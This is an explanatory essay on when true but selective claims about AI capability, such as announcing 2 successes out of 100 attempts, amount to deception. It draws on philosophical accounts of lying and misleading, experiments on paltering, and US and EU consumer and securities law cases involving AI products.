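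The consequences of failure also matter. When a failed attempt costs a few dollars, people can fail thousands of times, and a modest success rate is already useful. But a service whose failures can kill someone can't open until its success rate is close to 100%. Going from 2% to 80% can then be easier than closing the remaining gap, because each further reduction in the failure rate requires dealing with rarer situations.

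How a model succeeded also affects what to expect from it. A model that succeeds repeatedly on the same task, or gets steadily further before failing, is probably close to doing it reliably. A model that succeeded once, and needed a prepared route, expert hints or an already published solution, may be much further from reliability than the headline suggests, because the next task won't come with the same help.

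Some caution is needed even with these examples, because people remember the tests that models went on to pass. Irregular's elite challenges and the 56 Erdős conjectures on which Astra repeatedly failed got less attention than the Zero Energy result. To learn how often rare successes become common, someone would have to list the tasks that models only just managed in a given year and check them all a year later.

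The company's repair has most of the features of a fast case. Engineers can use tests to identify a good patch, run many attempts at little expense, and throw away bad patches before they do any harm. It is reasonable to expect a later model to do much better than 2% on similar faults, but one announcement is not enough to estimate when. If the company ran its previous model 100 times on the same fault and got no repairs, the 2 successes would be only slight evidence of a rising rate. Comparing the two models on a hundred different faults would show much more about how quickly the company's models are improving.

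## Deciding whether a misleading truth is deception

Whether a company deceived its readers might depend on what it intended, but how far its announcement should change their minds does not. Philosophers disagree most about whether people who believe their own publicity are deceiving others.

### Why the announcement is not a lie

Viebahn (2021), in *The Lying-Misleading Distinction*, gives the usual definition of lying as asserting something one believes to be false. The invented company knows that its words are true, so it has lied only if it also asserted that the model normally works. Whether it did depends on what counts as asserting.

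The philosopher Jennifer Saul holds that lying requires saying something false, not just conveying it. On her account, context can add to what a sentence says only if the sentence would otherwise be incomplete. "The model has finished" is incomplete until someone knows what the model has finished. "The model repaired the fault" is complete, so the company didn't say anything about how often the model succeeds. A review of Saul's 2012 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives her example of President Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship". The relationship had ended by then, so if "is" refers only to the present, the statement was true and Clinton misled people without lying.

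Andreas Stokke also thinks that liars have to say the falsehood, and adds that they must propose it as common ground, something everyone in the conversation can take for granted. For Stokke, what a speaker says depends partly on the question they are answering. Suppose a model rarely repairs old faults, and a reporter asks how often it does. "Nearly always" would be a lie, even though the words don't mention software. "It repaired one that had beaten our engineers for years" would be true but misleading.

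Viebahn thinks that whether a speaker lies or only misleads depends on what they commit themselves to, however they convey it. In his main example, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw the son yesterday and knows that he has since been killed. "He's fine" would be a lie. "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would only mislead, because the doctor, if asked how she knew he was still fine, could consistently reply that she had never claimed he was. The company could likewise deny having claimed that the model normally works.

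So the announcement isn't a lie on any of the three accounts, but they differ on the marketing that might surround it. If the company asked, "Did you know that our model now repairs old faults reliably?", it would be assuming the reliability instead of stating it. Viebahn would call that a lie, because the company couldn't consistently deny having claimed that the model is reliable, but by Saul's and Stokke's definitions it isn't one. The accounts differ similarly on a slogan such as "our model eats old bugs for breakfast", because nobody could take it literally and so the company can't defend it by its literal meaning.

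Marsili and Löhr, in *Saying, commitment, and the lying–misleading distinction*, object that Viebahn's test is circular, because it is supposed to reveal what a speaker was committed to, but one must already know that to judge whether a denial is consistent. They also think the test demands too much, since people who make ordinary assertions seldom have to prove that they know them. However, they distinguish implied meanings that replace the literal one, as in the bugs and breakfast examples, from those that add to it. The company's announcement is of the second kind, because the company means that the model repaired the fault and also implies that "it normally works". Even someone who accepts that people can lie in metaphors therefore need not call the announcement a lie.

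A person can also lie without deceiving anyone. Saul discusses a witness who, afraid for his life, denies having seen a murder, although everyone in court knows from camera footage that he saw it. Many people would call that a lie, yet he can't hope to deceive anyone. An executive who told auditors that the model succeeds nine times in ten, while they were looking at logs that showed otherwise, would be in the same position. Showing that the company didn't lie therefore does little to show whether it deceived anyone.

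### Deceiving on purpose

In *The Intent to Deceive* (1977), Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan listed eight ways to deceive. A deceiver can give someone a false belief, help them keep one, make them lose a true belief, or stop them from gaining one, and can do each of these by acting or by failing to act. The company's announcement gives readers a new false belief. If a customer later wrote to say they were pleased to have found a reliable repair tool, and the company didn't correct them, it would be helping them keep that false belief.

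Other philosophers think this list is too broad. A company that never mentioned its model would stop the public from learning that the model fails 98% of the time, but it is more natural to say that the company kept people in the dark than that it deceived them. In 2010, Thomas Carson defined deception as, roughly, intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver doesn't believe to be true. James Mahon, in his survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats definitions of this kind, which rule out accidental deception, as the traditional view.

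The company has read its logs, so it doesn't believe that the model normally works. It is harder to decide whether the company misled readers intentionally. Its managers might say that they wanted publicity and merely foresaw that some readers would get the wrong idea, much as a dentist foresees pain without aiming at it. That defence works only if the false belief was a side effect. If the announcement attracts customers because they think the model is reliable, the false belief is the means to the sale, and people intend the means they choose. A rough test is whether the company would have made the announcement if every reader had known about the 98 failures. Perhaps it would have if it was speaking to researchers, but it almost certainly wouldn't have if it was selling repairs.

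Suppose an engineer at the same company loves the model. She posts each success online and dismisses the failed runs as the result of bad instructions or bad luck. She deceives nobody on Carson's definition, because she sincerely believes what her followers come to believe, that the model normally works, even though they are as wrong as the people who read the press release.

### Deceiving without meaning to

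Biologists need a concept of deception that doesn't involve intentions. Females of some firefly species imitate the mating flashes of other species and eat the males that respond. In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms offered a definition that covers such cases. A signal carries misinformation if it raises the probability of something false or lowers the probability of the truth. It is deceptive if the sender systematically sends such misinformation and gains from it at the receiver's expense.

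Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, who also want an account that covers animals, argued that Skyrms's formula is flawed, partly because a signal can raise the probability of something false just by ruling out something else. Suppose a company's model repairs a fault in 2% of attempts, but readers give equal weight to three possible rates: 50%, 2% and one in a million. They know that the company made 100 attempts and would announce any success. An announcement of success all but eliminates the lowest rate, so the probability of the 50% rate rises from 33% to 54%, which is misinformation by Skyrms's test. But the probability of the true rate also rises, from 33% to 46%. These readers do not seem to have been misled, since they now know that the model can sometimes repair the fault.

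The definition works better for readers who don't suspect any selection. They become nearly certain of the 50% rate, and the company gains from their mistake. The enthusiastic engineer may also count as a deceiver by this standard. Her posts about successes earn her praise and new followers, and a post about a failure wouldn't. This strengthens her habit of posting successes, whether or not she notices why. If she gains nothing, or her followers lose nothing, she doesn't count as a deceiver.

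Skyrms's definition can show that a company's publicity works like a deceptive signal even when no single employee meant to deceive. But it can't establish blame, because it also applies to fireflies, and nobody thinks a firefly has done wrong. Someone still has to work out which employees, if any, should answer for the publicity.

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) suggests looking at whether the speaker cares about the truth. A liar does, because hiding the truth requires keeping track of it. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true, even if all of it happens to be. This description fits a press office that would have published the story without ever asking how often the model fails. It fits only fairly well, because the office presumably did check that the repair was real. If someone asked the engineer for the failure rate and she went off to count, she would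 be showing the concern for truth that a bullshitter lacks. If she dismissed the question, she would be closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter.

The forum post *On lies and liars* uses "lie" most broadly, to mean any communication that predictably makes people more wrong, including omissions and misdirection. By that standard, the engineer lies every time she posts.

### The argument over the word "lie"

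In July 2019, members of the rationalist community, an online movement interested in clear reasoning and the risks of AI, argued about people very like this engineer. Jessica Taylor started the argument with a post called *The AI Timelines Scam*, which claimed that money, status and politics were pushing people to predict that human-level AI would arrive soon and distorting the discussion of anyone who doubted it. She didn't claim that the people making the predictions knew they were wrong. When readers pressed her on this, she said she had no idea how aware the fraudster Bernie Madoff was that he was lying, but that he had certainly run a pyramid scheme.

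Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, objected in the comments to using "lie" or "scam" for the honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning. He said that if he called Taylor a liar and then explained that he only meant she had biases like everyone else, she would have every right to be offended. He also thought someone could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias towards late dates or towards either American political party. Taylor answered that she couldn't have written those essays equally well and that the pressure towards early dates was a real effect that could be studied.

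Alexander then argued in *Against Lie Inflation* that "lie" should be kept for statements the speaker knows to be false. His example was a technology entrepreneur who makes absurdly optimistic predictions but isn't lying, because he is so caught up in hype that he believes them. Nearly everyone reports biased beliefs, so if that counted as lying, the word would no longer distinguish some people from others.

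Defenders of Taylor replied that a wider category isn't an unlimited one. One of them suggested calling speakers deceptive if they make their listeners' predictions worse, had the knowledge to avoid doing so, and resist correction. The last condition separates deception from an ordinary mistake. Someone who says that 57 is prime, then accepts the correction on hearing that it is 3 times 19, has deceived nobody. Similarly, if the engineer starts mentioning the failed runs after a colleague reminds her of them, she was only careless before, but if she gets annoyed and carries on as usual, her sincerity is a weaker defence.

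Other people's experience gives Alexander's worry some support. Prospect's *We shouldn't overuse the term liar* describes how the CBA, a barristers' association, publicly accused the British minister Dominic Raab of lying. That would once have been a sensation, but such accusations had become so common that it was barely news. The fact-checking site PolitiFact avoids the word for a more practical reason, according to Poynter (2018). It uses "lie" only once a year, for its Lie of the Year, because checking whether a statement is false is much easier than establishing what the speaker knew.

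AI has since advanced far faster than Taylor expected. The people she criticised were right about AI, but that doesn't show that they had reasoned honestly. Someone with a financial interest in a conclusion will sometimes be right, and a listener in 2019 still had reason to discount what they said.

Three years later, Alexander made a claim about the news media that bears even more directly on rare successes. *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media* defends his earlier argument that media outlets, including the conspiracy site Infowars, very rarely make facts up and instead mislead by choosing which true facts to report. Readers had sent him examples of what they considered plain lies, and he went through them. In one, Infowars had argued that the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook school was a hoax because FBI statistics recorded no murders there that year. The FBI did record none, because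 its statistics are based on reports from local police and the state police investigated the shooting.

Alexander is lenient about what counts as a lie. The article's headline claimed that the FBI said nobody had been killed, but a zero in a table of local police reports is not such a statement. One of his readers also pointed out that a court had ordered the site's owner to pay $965 million for claiming that the bereaved parents were actors. But even if he undercounts the lies, his main point holds. A rule against false statements would miss much of what misleads people, including a company's true announcement of 2 successes that omits 98 failures.

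He also calls Infowars "deceptive", though he describes its writers as paranoid people who find the oddities they report suspicious. So he seems to accept that someone can deceive without knowingly saying anything false, and perhaps without doubting their own conclusion. On that point he is closer to Taylor than he appears in their 2019 exchange, though he still insists on the narrow meaning of "lie".

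### What ordinary speakers call a lie

Perhaps the narrow meaning of "lie" isn't the ordinary one. Wiegmann and Willemsen (2017), in *How the truth can make a great lie*, gave people in Britain short stories in which someone deceives someone else with true statements, and asked whether the speaker lied. In one, Jane has coffee with her former fiancé to finish a piece of work. When her jealous partner asks what she did in her lunch break, she truthfully says she ate in the cafeteria, had a coffee and went back to the office. Of the participants who read this version, 65% agreed she had lied. When she changed the subject instead of answering, only 30% did.

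In another story, a car salesman reassures a customer that his wife, his boss and his first love all find the boot of a certain car big enough, without mentioning that they are the same woman. Four in five participants said that he had lied. An AI company could mislead people in much the same way by saying that its AI had fixed a decade-old bug, resolved a major customer's complaint and outperformed its senior engineers, without mentioning that all three descriptions refer to a single repair.

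Participants in most of these experiments could only agree or disagree that the speaker had lied. Wiegmann and Willemsen themselves suggest that some people may have agreed just to express disapproval. Other researchers have found that whether people call a misleading truth a lie depends on the kind of implicature and on how the question is asked. In *Are False Implicatures Lies?* (2019), Benjamin Weissman and Marina Terkourafi tested many kinds, and people mostly didn't rate them as lies, with some exceptions. In another set of experiments, when the available answers discouraged participants from taking the speaker's point of view, they tended not to call true but deceptive statements lies, though they still called false statements lies.

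Those experiments also give critics a reason to be careful about calling a misleading truth a lie. When people heard that someone was lying, they strongly inferred that what the person had said was false. If a critic calls the company's announcement a lie, many readers will therefore conclude that the repair never happened. The critic will have misled them, and the company would seem to have been right all along once it demonstrated the repair.

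### Is misleading people any better than lying to them?

Many people think it is better for the doctor to say that she saw the son yesterday than to say that he is fine. Jonathan Adler, developing an idea of Kant's, suggests this is because a liar is fully responsible for the hearer's false belief, while someone who misleads shares the responsibility with the hearer, a rational adult who drew the inference.

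Saul replies by comparing two mugging victims, one who stays on safe streets and one who wanders through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet on display. The second victim did more to bring the mugging about, but the mugger is no less guilty. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions the comparison because a mugging victim doesn't have to do anything, whereas nobody can be misled without forming a belief. That seems a fair objection when the hearer could easily have asked another question. It has much less force in the company's case, because readers can't question a press release and only the company has the logs.

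Saul argues that lying and misleading usually have the same motive and result and differ only in method, which she thinks has no moral importance here. In her view, someone who has decided to mislead might as well "just go ahead and lie", except in special cases such as testimony under oath. She thinks misleading feels better because we mistake our opinion of the person for an opinion of the act. Some people take trouble to avoid lying because they believe it is worse, and that may be to their credit even if misleading is no better.

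Seana Shiffrin holds that lying is wrong in a way that deception in general isn't. People can cooperate, make promises and understand each other only if they have a reliable way to say what they think. This requires words to have precise meanings, and listeners to be able to treat a speaker's words as authoritative about what the speaker thinks. A liar abuses this shared means of communication, which is wrong whether or not anyone comes to believe something false.

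Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, thinks each of them is half right. He agrees with Shiffrin that abusing communication is a separate wrong, because method can matter. Asking for a neighbour's bicycle is morally different from taking it at night, even if the bicycle ends up in the same garage. But Barber sees no reason why only literal falsehoods should abuse communication. A speaker who insinuates can deny it later, which makes the deception harder to prove but no less wrong. He compares two shoplifters, one who disables the security tags and one who drops things into his bag and claims, when caught, to have forgotten them. The second is just as much a thief, even though he has a better excuse ready.

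Barber therefore proposes to judge dishonesty instead of lying. He defines dishonesty as expressing something one knows to be untrue, whether by saying it or by hinting at it. Expressing something means acting with the intention that the audience recognise what one is doing. Someone who scatters a neighbour's rubbish over the lawn to make the neighbour think there are foxes about deceives without expressing anything, because the trick depends on the neighbour not recognising it. Someone who remarks "I never realised we had foxes" expresses a falsehood and is dishonest.

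This separates two kinds of announcement the company could make. If it prints the repair under the headline "Old bugs have met their match", it is hinting that the model can handle such bugs, and the announcement is dishonest. If it publishes a dry account of the repair and privately hopes readers will generalise, it is closer to the person with the rubbish. It is trying to deceive, but it hasn't expressed the false conclusion. Barber doesn't say the second is less bad. Planting misleading evidence can do more damage than a lie, since the victim can't trace it to an untrustworthy source. Neither description fits the engineer who believes in her model, because she doesn't know what she suggests is untrue.

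The proposal's weakness is that it depends on intentions, which a careful press office won't write down. Barber accepts that dishonesty will often be hard to prove, but thinks this is no reason to excuse it.

### How palterers and their targets judge it

People who palter, or mislead with true statements, tend to consider it more ethical than lying. In one of Rogers and colleagues' negotiation experiments, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. When a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems, half could admit the failures or claim there had been none. The others could admit them or palter by replying that the car drove smoothly and had started the week before in freezing weather. Admitting the failures gave a 30% chance of earning a dollar, lying 80% and paltering 60%. Despite the lower odds, 71% of those who could palter did, compared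 with 55% of those who could lie. On a seven-point scale, people rated the ethics of the palter at 4.05 and those of the lie at 2.12.

Paltering misled its targets about as well as lying did. Eighty students each sold a plot of land, face to face, to a buyer who was secretly working for the experimenters. The land was worth most to a commercial developer, and the sellers asked what the buyer planned. Some buyers told the truth, some lied and said they would build homes, and some paltered with true but misleading statements such as "We have only ever developed residential property before". Afterwards, 92% of the sellers who heard the truth believed the buyer planned commercial development, compared with 8% of those who heard the palter and 3% of those who heard the lie. The lowest price sellers would accept averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million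 after the lie.

The sellers then learned the buyer's real plans. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the truthful buyers' honesty at about 6, the palterers' at about 3 and the liars' at 2.3. The difference between palterers and liars was too small to be statistically significant.

The targets of a palter judge it more harshly than the people who use it. In an online version with 98 pairs, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers they had misled rated it at 2.8. Pairs whose buyers were told to palter also failed to reach a deal more often, at 15% compared with 2% of pairs whose buyers were told to be honest. Palterers who reached a deal earned $1.6 million more on average, but this advantage disappeared when failed deals were counted. A fifth of the buyers told to be honest paltered anyway.

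A final experiment with 255 people compared paltering (misleading someone with true statements) in response to a direct question with paltering unprompted. People rated themselves as less ethical when they had been asked a direct question (2.74 compared with 3.41). A press release is usually unprompted. The experiment suggests that a company's staff would find it harder to justify telling the story of the model's best repair if a reporter had asked how often the model succeeds.

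The participants negotiated over imaginary cars and land, with small real payments, and none of them were reading about technology. In 2023, a Harvard inquiry concluded that one of the five authors, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Some of her co-authors have since published accounts of who collected the data for their joint work. In the account for this paper, Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49*, three of the other four authors say that Gino was involved in collecting data only for the second pilot study. The fourth, Richard Zeckhauser, answers "don't know" for every study.

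That pilot was a survey of 184 executives on a Harvard negotiation course. Of these, 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% said they told outright lies that often. Todd Rogers says he has the raw data and has posted it online. None of the experiments depends on the pilot, but anyone quoting the 52% should probably check the data first.

### Five questions

The rival definitions disagree about a word, but they look at much the same facts. Anyone deciding what to think of a true but misleading claim can ask about those facts directly:

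1. Was it predictable that this audience would draw the inference?
2. Is the inference false?
3. Does it matter to anything the audience will decide?
4. Did the speaker know all this, or at least have reason to know it?
5. Could a short addition have prevented the mistake?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, no one is much to blame. If all three answers are yes, the fourth matters most. A speaker who knew, and left out a short addition that would have prevented the mistake, has deceived. A speaker who didn't know but had reason to has been careless. A speaker who neither knew nor had reason to know has been neither deceptive nor careless, although the claim is still a misleading truth.

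The fifth question is there because no announcement can prevent every misunderstanding. If correcting the false impression would have taken three pages on statistics, the speaker may have a good excuse for leaving them out. The excuse fails if the speaker wanted the false impression, because they would then have left out even a short correction.

This procedure is stricter than Carson's definition in one respect, because it counts knowingly letting people be misled as deception, even without proof that the speaker aimed to mislead them. Someone who prefers the traditional view can call that "knowingly misleading" and keep "deception" for cases where the aim is clear. But outsiders can rarely prove an aim, and if a company knew that adding "in 2 of 100 attempts" would prevent a serious mistake and left it out, it has little reason to object to the word "deception".

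Here are four variants of the company's case. In the first, the press office writes those words into its draft and a manager deletes them. In the second, the enthusiastic engineer, who has watched most of the 98 failures, posts about the repair on her own account. In the third, a customer who knows nothing about the logs tries the model once on the same fault, gets a working repair and posts about it. In the fourth, the company privately sends the repair to the volunteers who maintain the faulty software and writes that its model made the repair without help.

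| Question | Manager's deletion | Engineer's post | Customer's post | Note to volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| False? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it matter? | Yes, to buyers | Yes, to followers choosing a tool | Yes, to the same people | No, they only need a patch that works |
| Did the speaker know? | Yes | No, but she had reason to | No, and had no reason to | Yes |
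| Would a short addition have helped? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Verdict | Deception | Carelessness | Neither | Neither |

The manager's case is easy to judge because the deletion shows that someone foresaw the mistake and that four or five words would have prevented it. It would be harder if the press office had never asked for the number of attempts. Publicists at an AI company should know that developers run a model many times, so not asking is careless at best. If they didn't ask because they suspected the answer, they knew enough for the claim to count as deception.

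At first the engineer is only careless. She honestly misjudges the model because she forgets its failures, but she saw most of them and could have counted them. Once someone has shown her the count, posting again without it is deception, because she now knows what she is leaving out. This is true even if she still thinks the model is wonderful.

The customer can badly mislead readers without meaning to or being careless. Suppose 50 customers each try the model once on this fault. There is a 64% chance that at least one gets a repair, and the one who does is the one who posts. Adding a detail to the post wouldn't help. The obvious one, "on my very first try", is true and would strengthen the false impression. Readers would need to know how the other 49 attempts went, but those customers had nothing to report.

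The company's note may well give the volunteers too high an opinion of the model. If the company hoped for that, the traditional definitions would count the note as a small deception. But the volunteers can test the patch themselves, and the number of attempts it took doesn't affect whether they should install it. If one of them writes back to ask whether the model could work through the rest of their old faults, the success rate does matter to what they do next, and the company can't honestly answer without mentioning the 98 failures.

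## When the law treats a true claim as deceptive

An American company can break consumer protection law with an advertisement that is literally true and written in good faith. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces much of that law, has used the same test for over forty years. Under its policy statement (FTC, 1983), a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. Intent isn't part of the test, so the invented company couldn't defend itself by pointing out that its spokeswoman never saw the logs. The FTC also doesn't have to find a customer whom the claim fooled.

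### The overall impression

The FTC judges an advertisement by the "net impression" it leaves. In 1975 it ruled against the maker of Listerine, whose label put the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a mention of colds and sore throats. Readers would naturally conclude that the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds, which it can't. Accurate information further down the page may not make up for a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline.

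Suppose the company describes the repair on the page where it sells access to its model. Under the FTC's policy statement, a true claim can be deceptive if it gives people a reasonable but mistaken expectation and the advertiser leaves out what would correct it. A buyer who reads about the repair could reasonably expect the model to work most of the time. The FTC presumes that information about whether a product works is material, so it wouldn't have to prove that buyers care about the 98 failures. But because the company only implied that the model normally works, the FTC might have to prove that buyers draw that inference, perhaps with a survey.

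The company's best defence would be that its audience was engineers, who may know that developers pick out their best runs. The FTC judges a claim aimed at specialists by how a reasonable specialist would understand it. The law also doesn't protect people who misread a claim unreasonably, such as, in the FTC's example, someone who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a claim is deceptive if it misleads even a significant minority of reasonable consumers, so it wouldn't be enough that most engineers know better.

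The closest precedent for a rare success predates the policy statement. J.B. Williams sold the iron tonic Geritol as a remedy for tiredness, but it helped only the small minority of tired people whose tiredness came from a lack of iron. In 1965 the FTC held that this limitation was material and ordered J.B. Williams to say in its advertisements that most tired people would get no benefit. An appeals court largely upheld the decision in 1967. Geritol's successes were real, as the two repairs are, but the advertisements misled people by leaving out how rare those successes were.

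### "Up to" and the star customer

When a product's results vary, advertisers often promise "up to" some figure. In 2012 the FTC settled with five sellers of replacement windows that had advertised large savings on energy bills. The settlements allowed them to claim savings of "up to" a given amount only if they could show that all or almost all buyers were likely to get that amount. The settlements bind only those five sellers, but they show that the FTC thinks the words "up to" give advertisers little protection.

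The company might advertise that its model repairs old faults "in as little as one attempt". If other faults are as hard as this one, that would be true for about one customer in 50. The average customer would need 50 attempts, so the claim would fail the test in the window settlements by a wide margin.

A true testimonial can also mislead if the customer's results were unusually good. Until 2009, the FTC let advertisers use such testimonials if they added a line such as "results not typical". Under its current endorsement guides, an advertiser that can't show that the customer's experience is representative should state clearly what buyers can generally expect. The guides aren't binding, but they set out how the FTC interprets the law on deceptive advertising.

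A customer who posts, unpaid and unprompted, that an AI model made a repair on the first try isn't advertising. If the company copies the post onto its sales page, the post becomes an endorsement. The company should then add that the model repairs the fault in about 2% of attempts, a figure the company knows but the customer had no way of knowing.

### The European rule

Under Article 6 of the European Union's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a commercial practice can be misleading "even if the information is factually correct". It is misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer about certain subjects and to change the consumer's decision about a purchase. Those subjects include the results to expect from using a product and the results and material features of any tests on it, and the company's missing denominator falls under both.

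Article 7 separately covers leaving out information that the average consumer needs. It allows for the limits of the medium, so a company has some excuse for omitting a long statistical explanation from a short advertisement. That excuse would not cover omitting "in 2 of 100 attempts", which is short enough to fit almost anywhere.

A company's good intentions don't excuse a misleading claim in the EU either. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian travel agency that had advertised exclusive rights to certain hotels. The hotels had promised this in their contracts but broke the promise. The court held that a false claim of this kind is a misleading practice even if the agency took all reasonable care.

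The directive protects only people buying for purposes outside their work. A hobbyist who pays for the repair tool is covered, but a software firm has to rely on a separate directive about misleading advertising to businesses. The FTC can protect both private individuals and businesses.

### Half-truths told to investors

Rule 10b-5(b), the American securities rule that investors most often cite when they sue over misleading statements, prohibits untrue statements of material fact. It also prohibits half-truths, which are statements made misleading by the omission of a material fact. Baker and Dikkers (2024), in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*, quote the Supreme Court's description of half-truths as representations that "state the truth only so far as it goes".

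The Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil, and investors complained that it had concealed how a coming limit on sulphur in ships' fuel would affect that business. The Court held unanimously that even if regulations require a company to disclose something, investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over its silence unless the silence makes one of its statements misleading. It compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to him telling them only that he had dessert.

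Any shareholders in the invented company can't use this rule to complain about the 98 failures if the company never mentions its model. Once it announces the repair, they can argue that it told a half-truth by leaving out the failures. They might still lose, as investors did in September 2026 in a suit accusing UiPath, a software company, of hiding that it was losing customers. Mondaq's *Southern District Of New York Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action* reports the judge's reasoning that UiPath had never said it wasn't losing customers, so it had no duty to tell investors that it was. The invented company could similarly reply that it never said its model had not failed.

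Investors must also show scienter, meaning that the speaker intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless about it. Since 1995 they have had to begin a case by alleging facts that strongly suggest this, before they can demand internal documents. The logs would be the best evidence against the company, but investors would have to know roughly what was in them before a court would let them look. Many suits therefore rely on former employees. If a manager had deleted "in 2 of 100 attempts" from a draft, investors would probably learn of it only if someone in the press office told them.

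When a company raises money by selling securities, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can act against half-truths under a different provision, Section 17(a)(2), which requires only negligence. If a spokeswoman should have asked how many attempts there were but didn't, the SEC could take action against the company, although investors suing for fraud would probably fail.

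### Why vague praise is safer

Courts dismiss lawsuits over puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable person would rely on it. The FTC also recognises puffery but interprets it narrowly in its policy statement. One company advertised a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" and argued that nobody would take the phrase seriously. The FTC disagreed because the rest of the advertisement made grossly exaggerated claims, which the phrase would make buyers more likely to believe.

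Investors have had less success suing over such phrases. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) describes a suit over the self-driving cars of Cruise, a unit of General Motors. The judge dismissed complaints about the phrase "fully driverless" but allowed one about "Level 4 autonomy" to proceed, because that is a technical standard and the court couldn't yet tell whether the cars met it. Both phrases mean roughly that the car drives without human help. The software company GitLab won a dismissal partly because it had introduced its claims about AI with phrases such as "we believe".

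The headline "Old bugs have met their match" would therefore probably cause the company less trouble with investors than "repairs 90% of old bugs". Pao and colleagues expect companies to use vaguer descriptions as a result, and they regret this. Vague praise leaves readers to guess the success rate. Although a company that truthfully writes "2 of 100 attempts" risks little by being precise, its lawyers may still prefer the slogan.

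### False claims about AI

Most of the AI cases so far concern false claims. In April 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery dealt with one in *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak ("Itzik") On, et al.* (2026). The founders of a phone app had told an investor that it provided a "fully autonomous exercise coach". They had no working product, and under questioning one of them called the claim a "vision". According to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026), the court granted partial summary judgment, and the ruling suggests that Delaware judges won't always excuse inflated AI claims as puffery.

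The FTC's case against Workado is closer to one about a rare success. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as over 98 percent accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT, according to the Federal Register (2025). The National Law Review reports that independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose writing. The FTC described this as no better than a coin toss when it announced the settlement in April 2025.

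The advertisement also said that Workado had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing. If the tool did reach 98% accuracy on academic papers, Workado could truthfully have advertised that figure for academic papers, but extending it to all other writing made the claim false. The FTC's final order requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any accuracy it advertises.

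### The 95% that Presto reported

Presto Automation sold restaurants a speech recognition system for taking drive-through orders. The SEC's order against it, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc.* (2025), covers both a false claim and a misleading statistic. Presto told investors that the system eliminated human order taking. But the first version built on its own technology only converted speech to text, and workers abroad, mostly in the Philippines and India, then entered every order. A later version still needed a worker for about 70% of orders.

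Presto also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, meaning the share of orders in which restaurant staff didn't have to step in. An order still counted if a worker in Manila had entered all of it. The SEC found the rate misleading because investors would think that people were hardly involved, though it didn't dispute that the number made sense under Presto's definition. One executive had warned colleagues that they were giving investors the figure while the AI was "doing NONE of the work".

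Even under Presto's own definition, the figure was unrepresentative by the end of 2023. That December, after learning of the SEC's investigation, Presto disclosed that the rate averaged 85% across the restaurants using its own technology and reached 95% at only some of them.

Despite the internal warnings, the SEC relied on Section 17(a)(2), so it didn't have to prove intent. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC considered Presto's poor finances and imposed no fine. Such cases may now be rarer. Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) cites Bloomberg Law reporting that the SEC has stepped back from pursuing exaggerated AI claims.

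### Tesla's names in three courts

Different laws can treat the same kind of claim differently, as Tesla's driver assistance shows. Tesla's cars can steer and brake by themselves, but the driver must watch the road throughout. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that the California DMV, which licenses car makers and dealers, adopted an administrative judge's ruling that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. Guessing Headlights' *Tesla faces a 90-day Ultimatum in California* quotes the judge's reasoning that a reasonable consumer would probably think a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" could travel safely without a driver's constant attention.

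Tesla replied that nobody could buy either feature without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that the car wasn't autonomous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026). It also objected that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses and relied mostly on one law professor, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). The objection about witnesses has some force, since what consumers understand is a factual question that a survey could have tested. The argument about repeated statements is weaker, because a feature's name appears everywhere and people can see it without reading on to the correction.

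In *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), the California DMV confirmed in February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". These changes let Tesla avoid a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla had sued to overturn the ruling a few days earlier, and no court appears to have decided the case yet.

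Investors who sued over Tesla's statements about self-driving lost in the federal appeals court for the western states in December 2025, two weeks before the DMV's decision. Pao and colleagues explain that the court distinguished Elon Musk's claim that people drive more safely with the technology's help from a claim that the technology drives more safely than people. Tesla had also warned investors that the technology was complex and still changing, which made it harder to infer that the missed deadlines were fraud.

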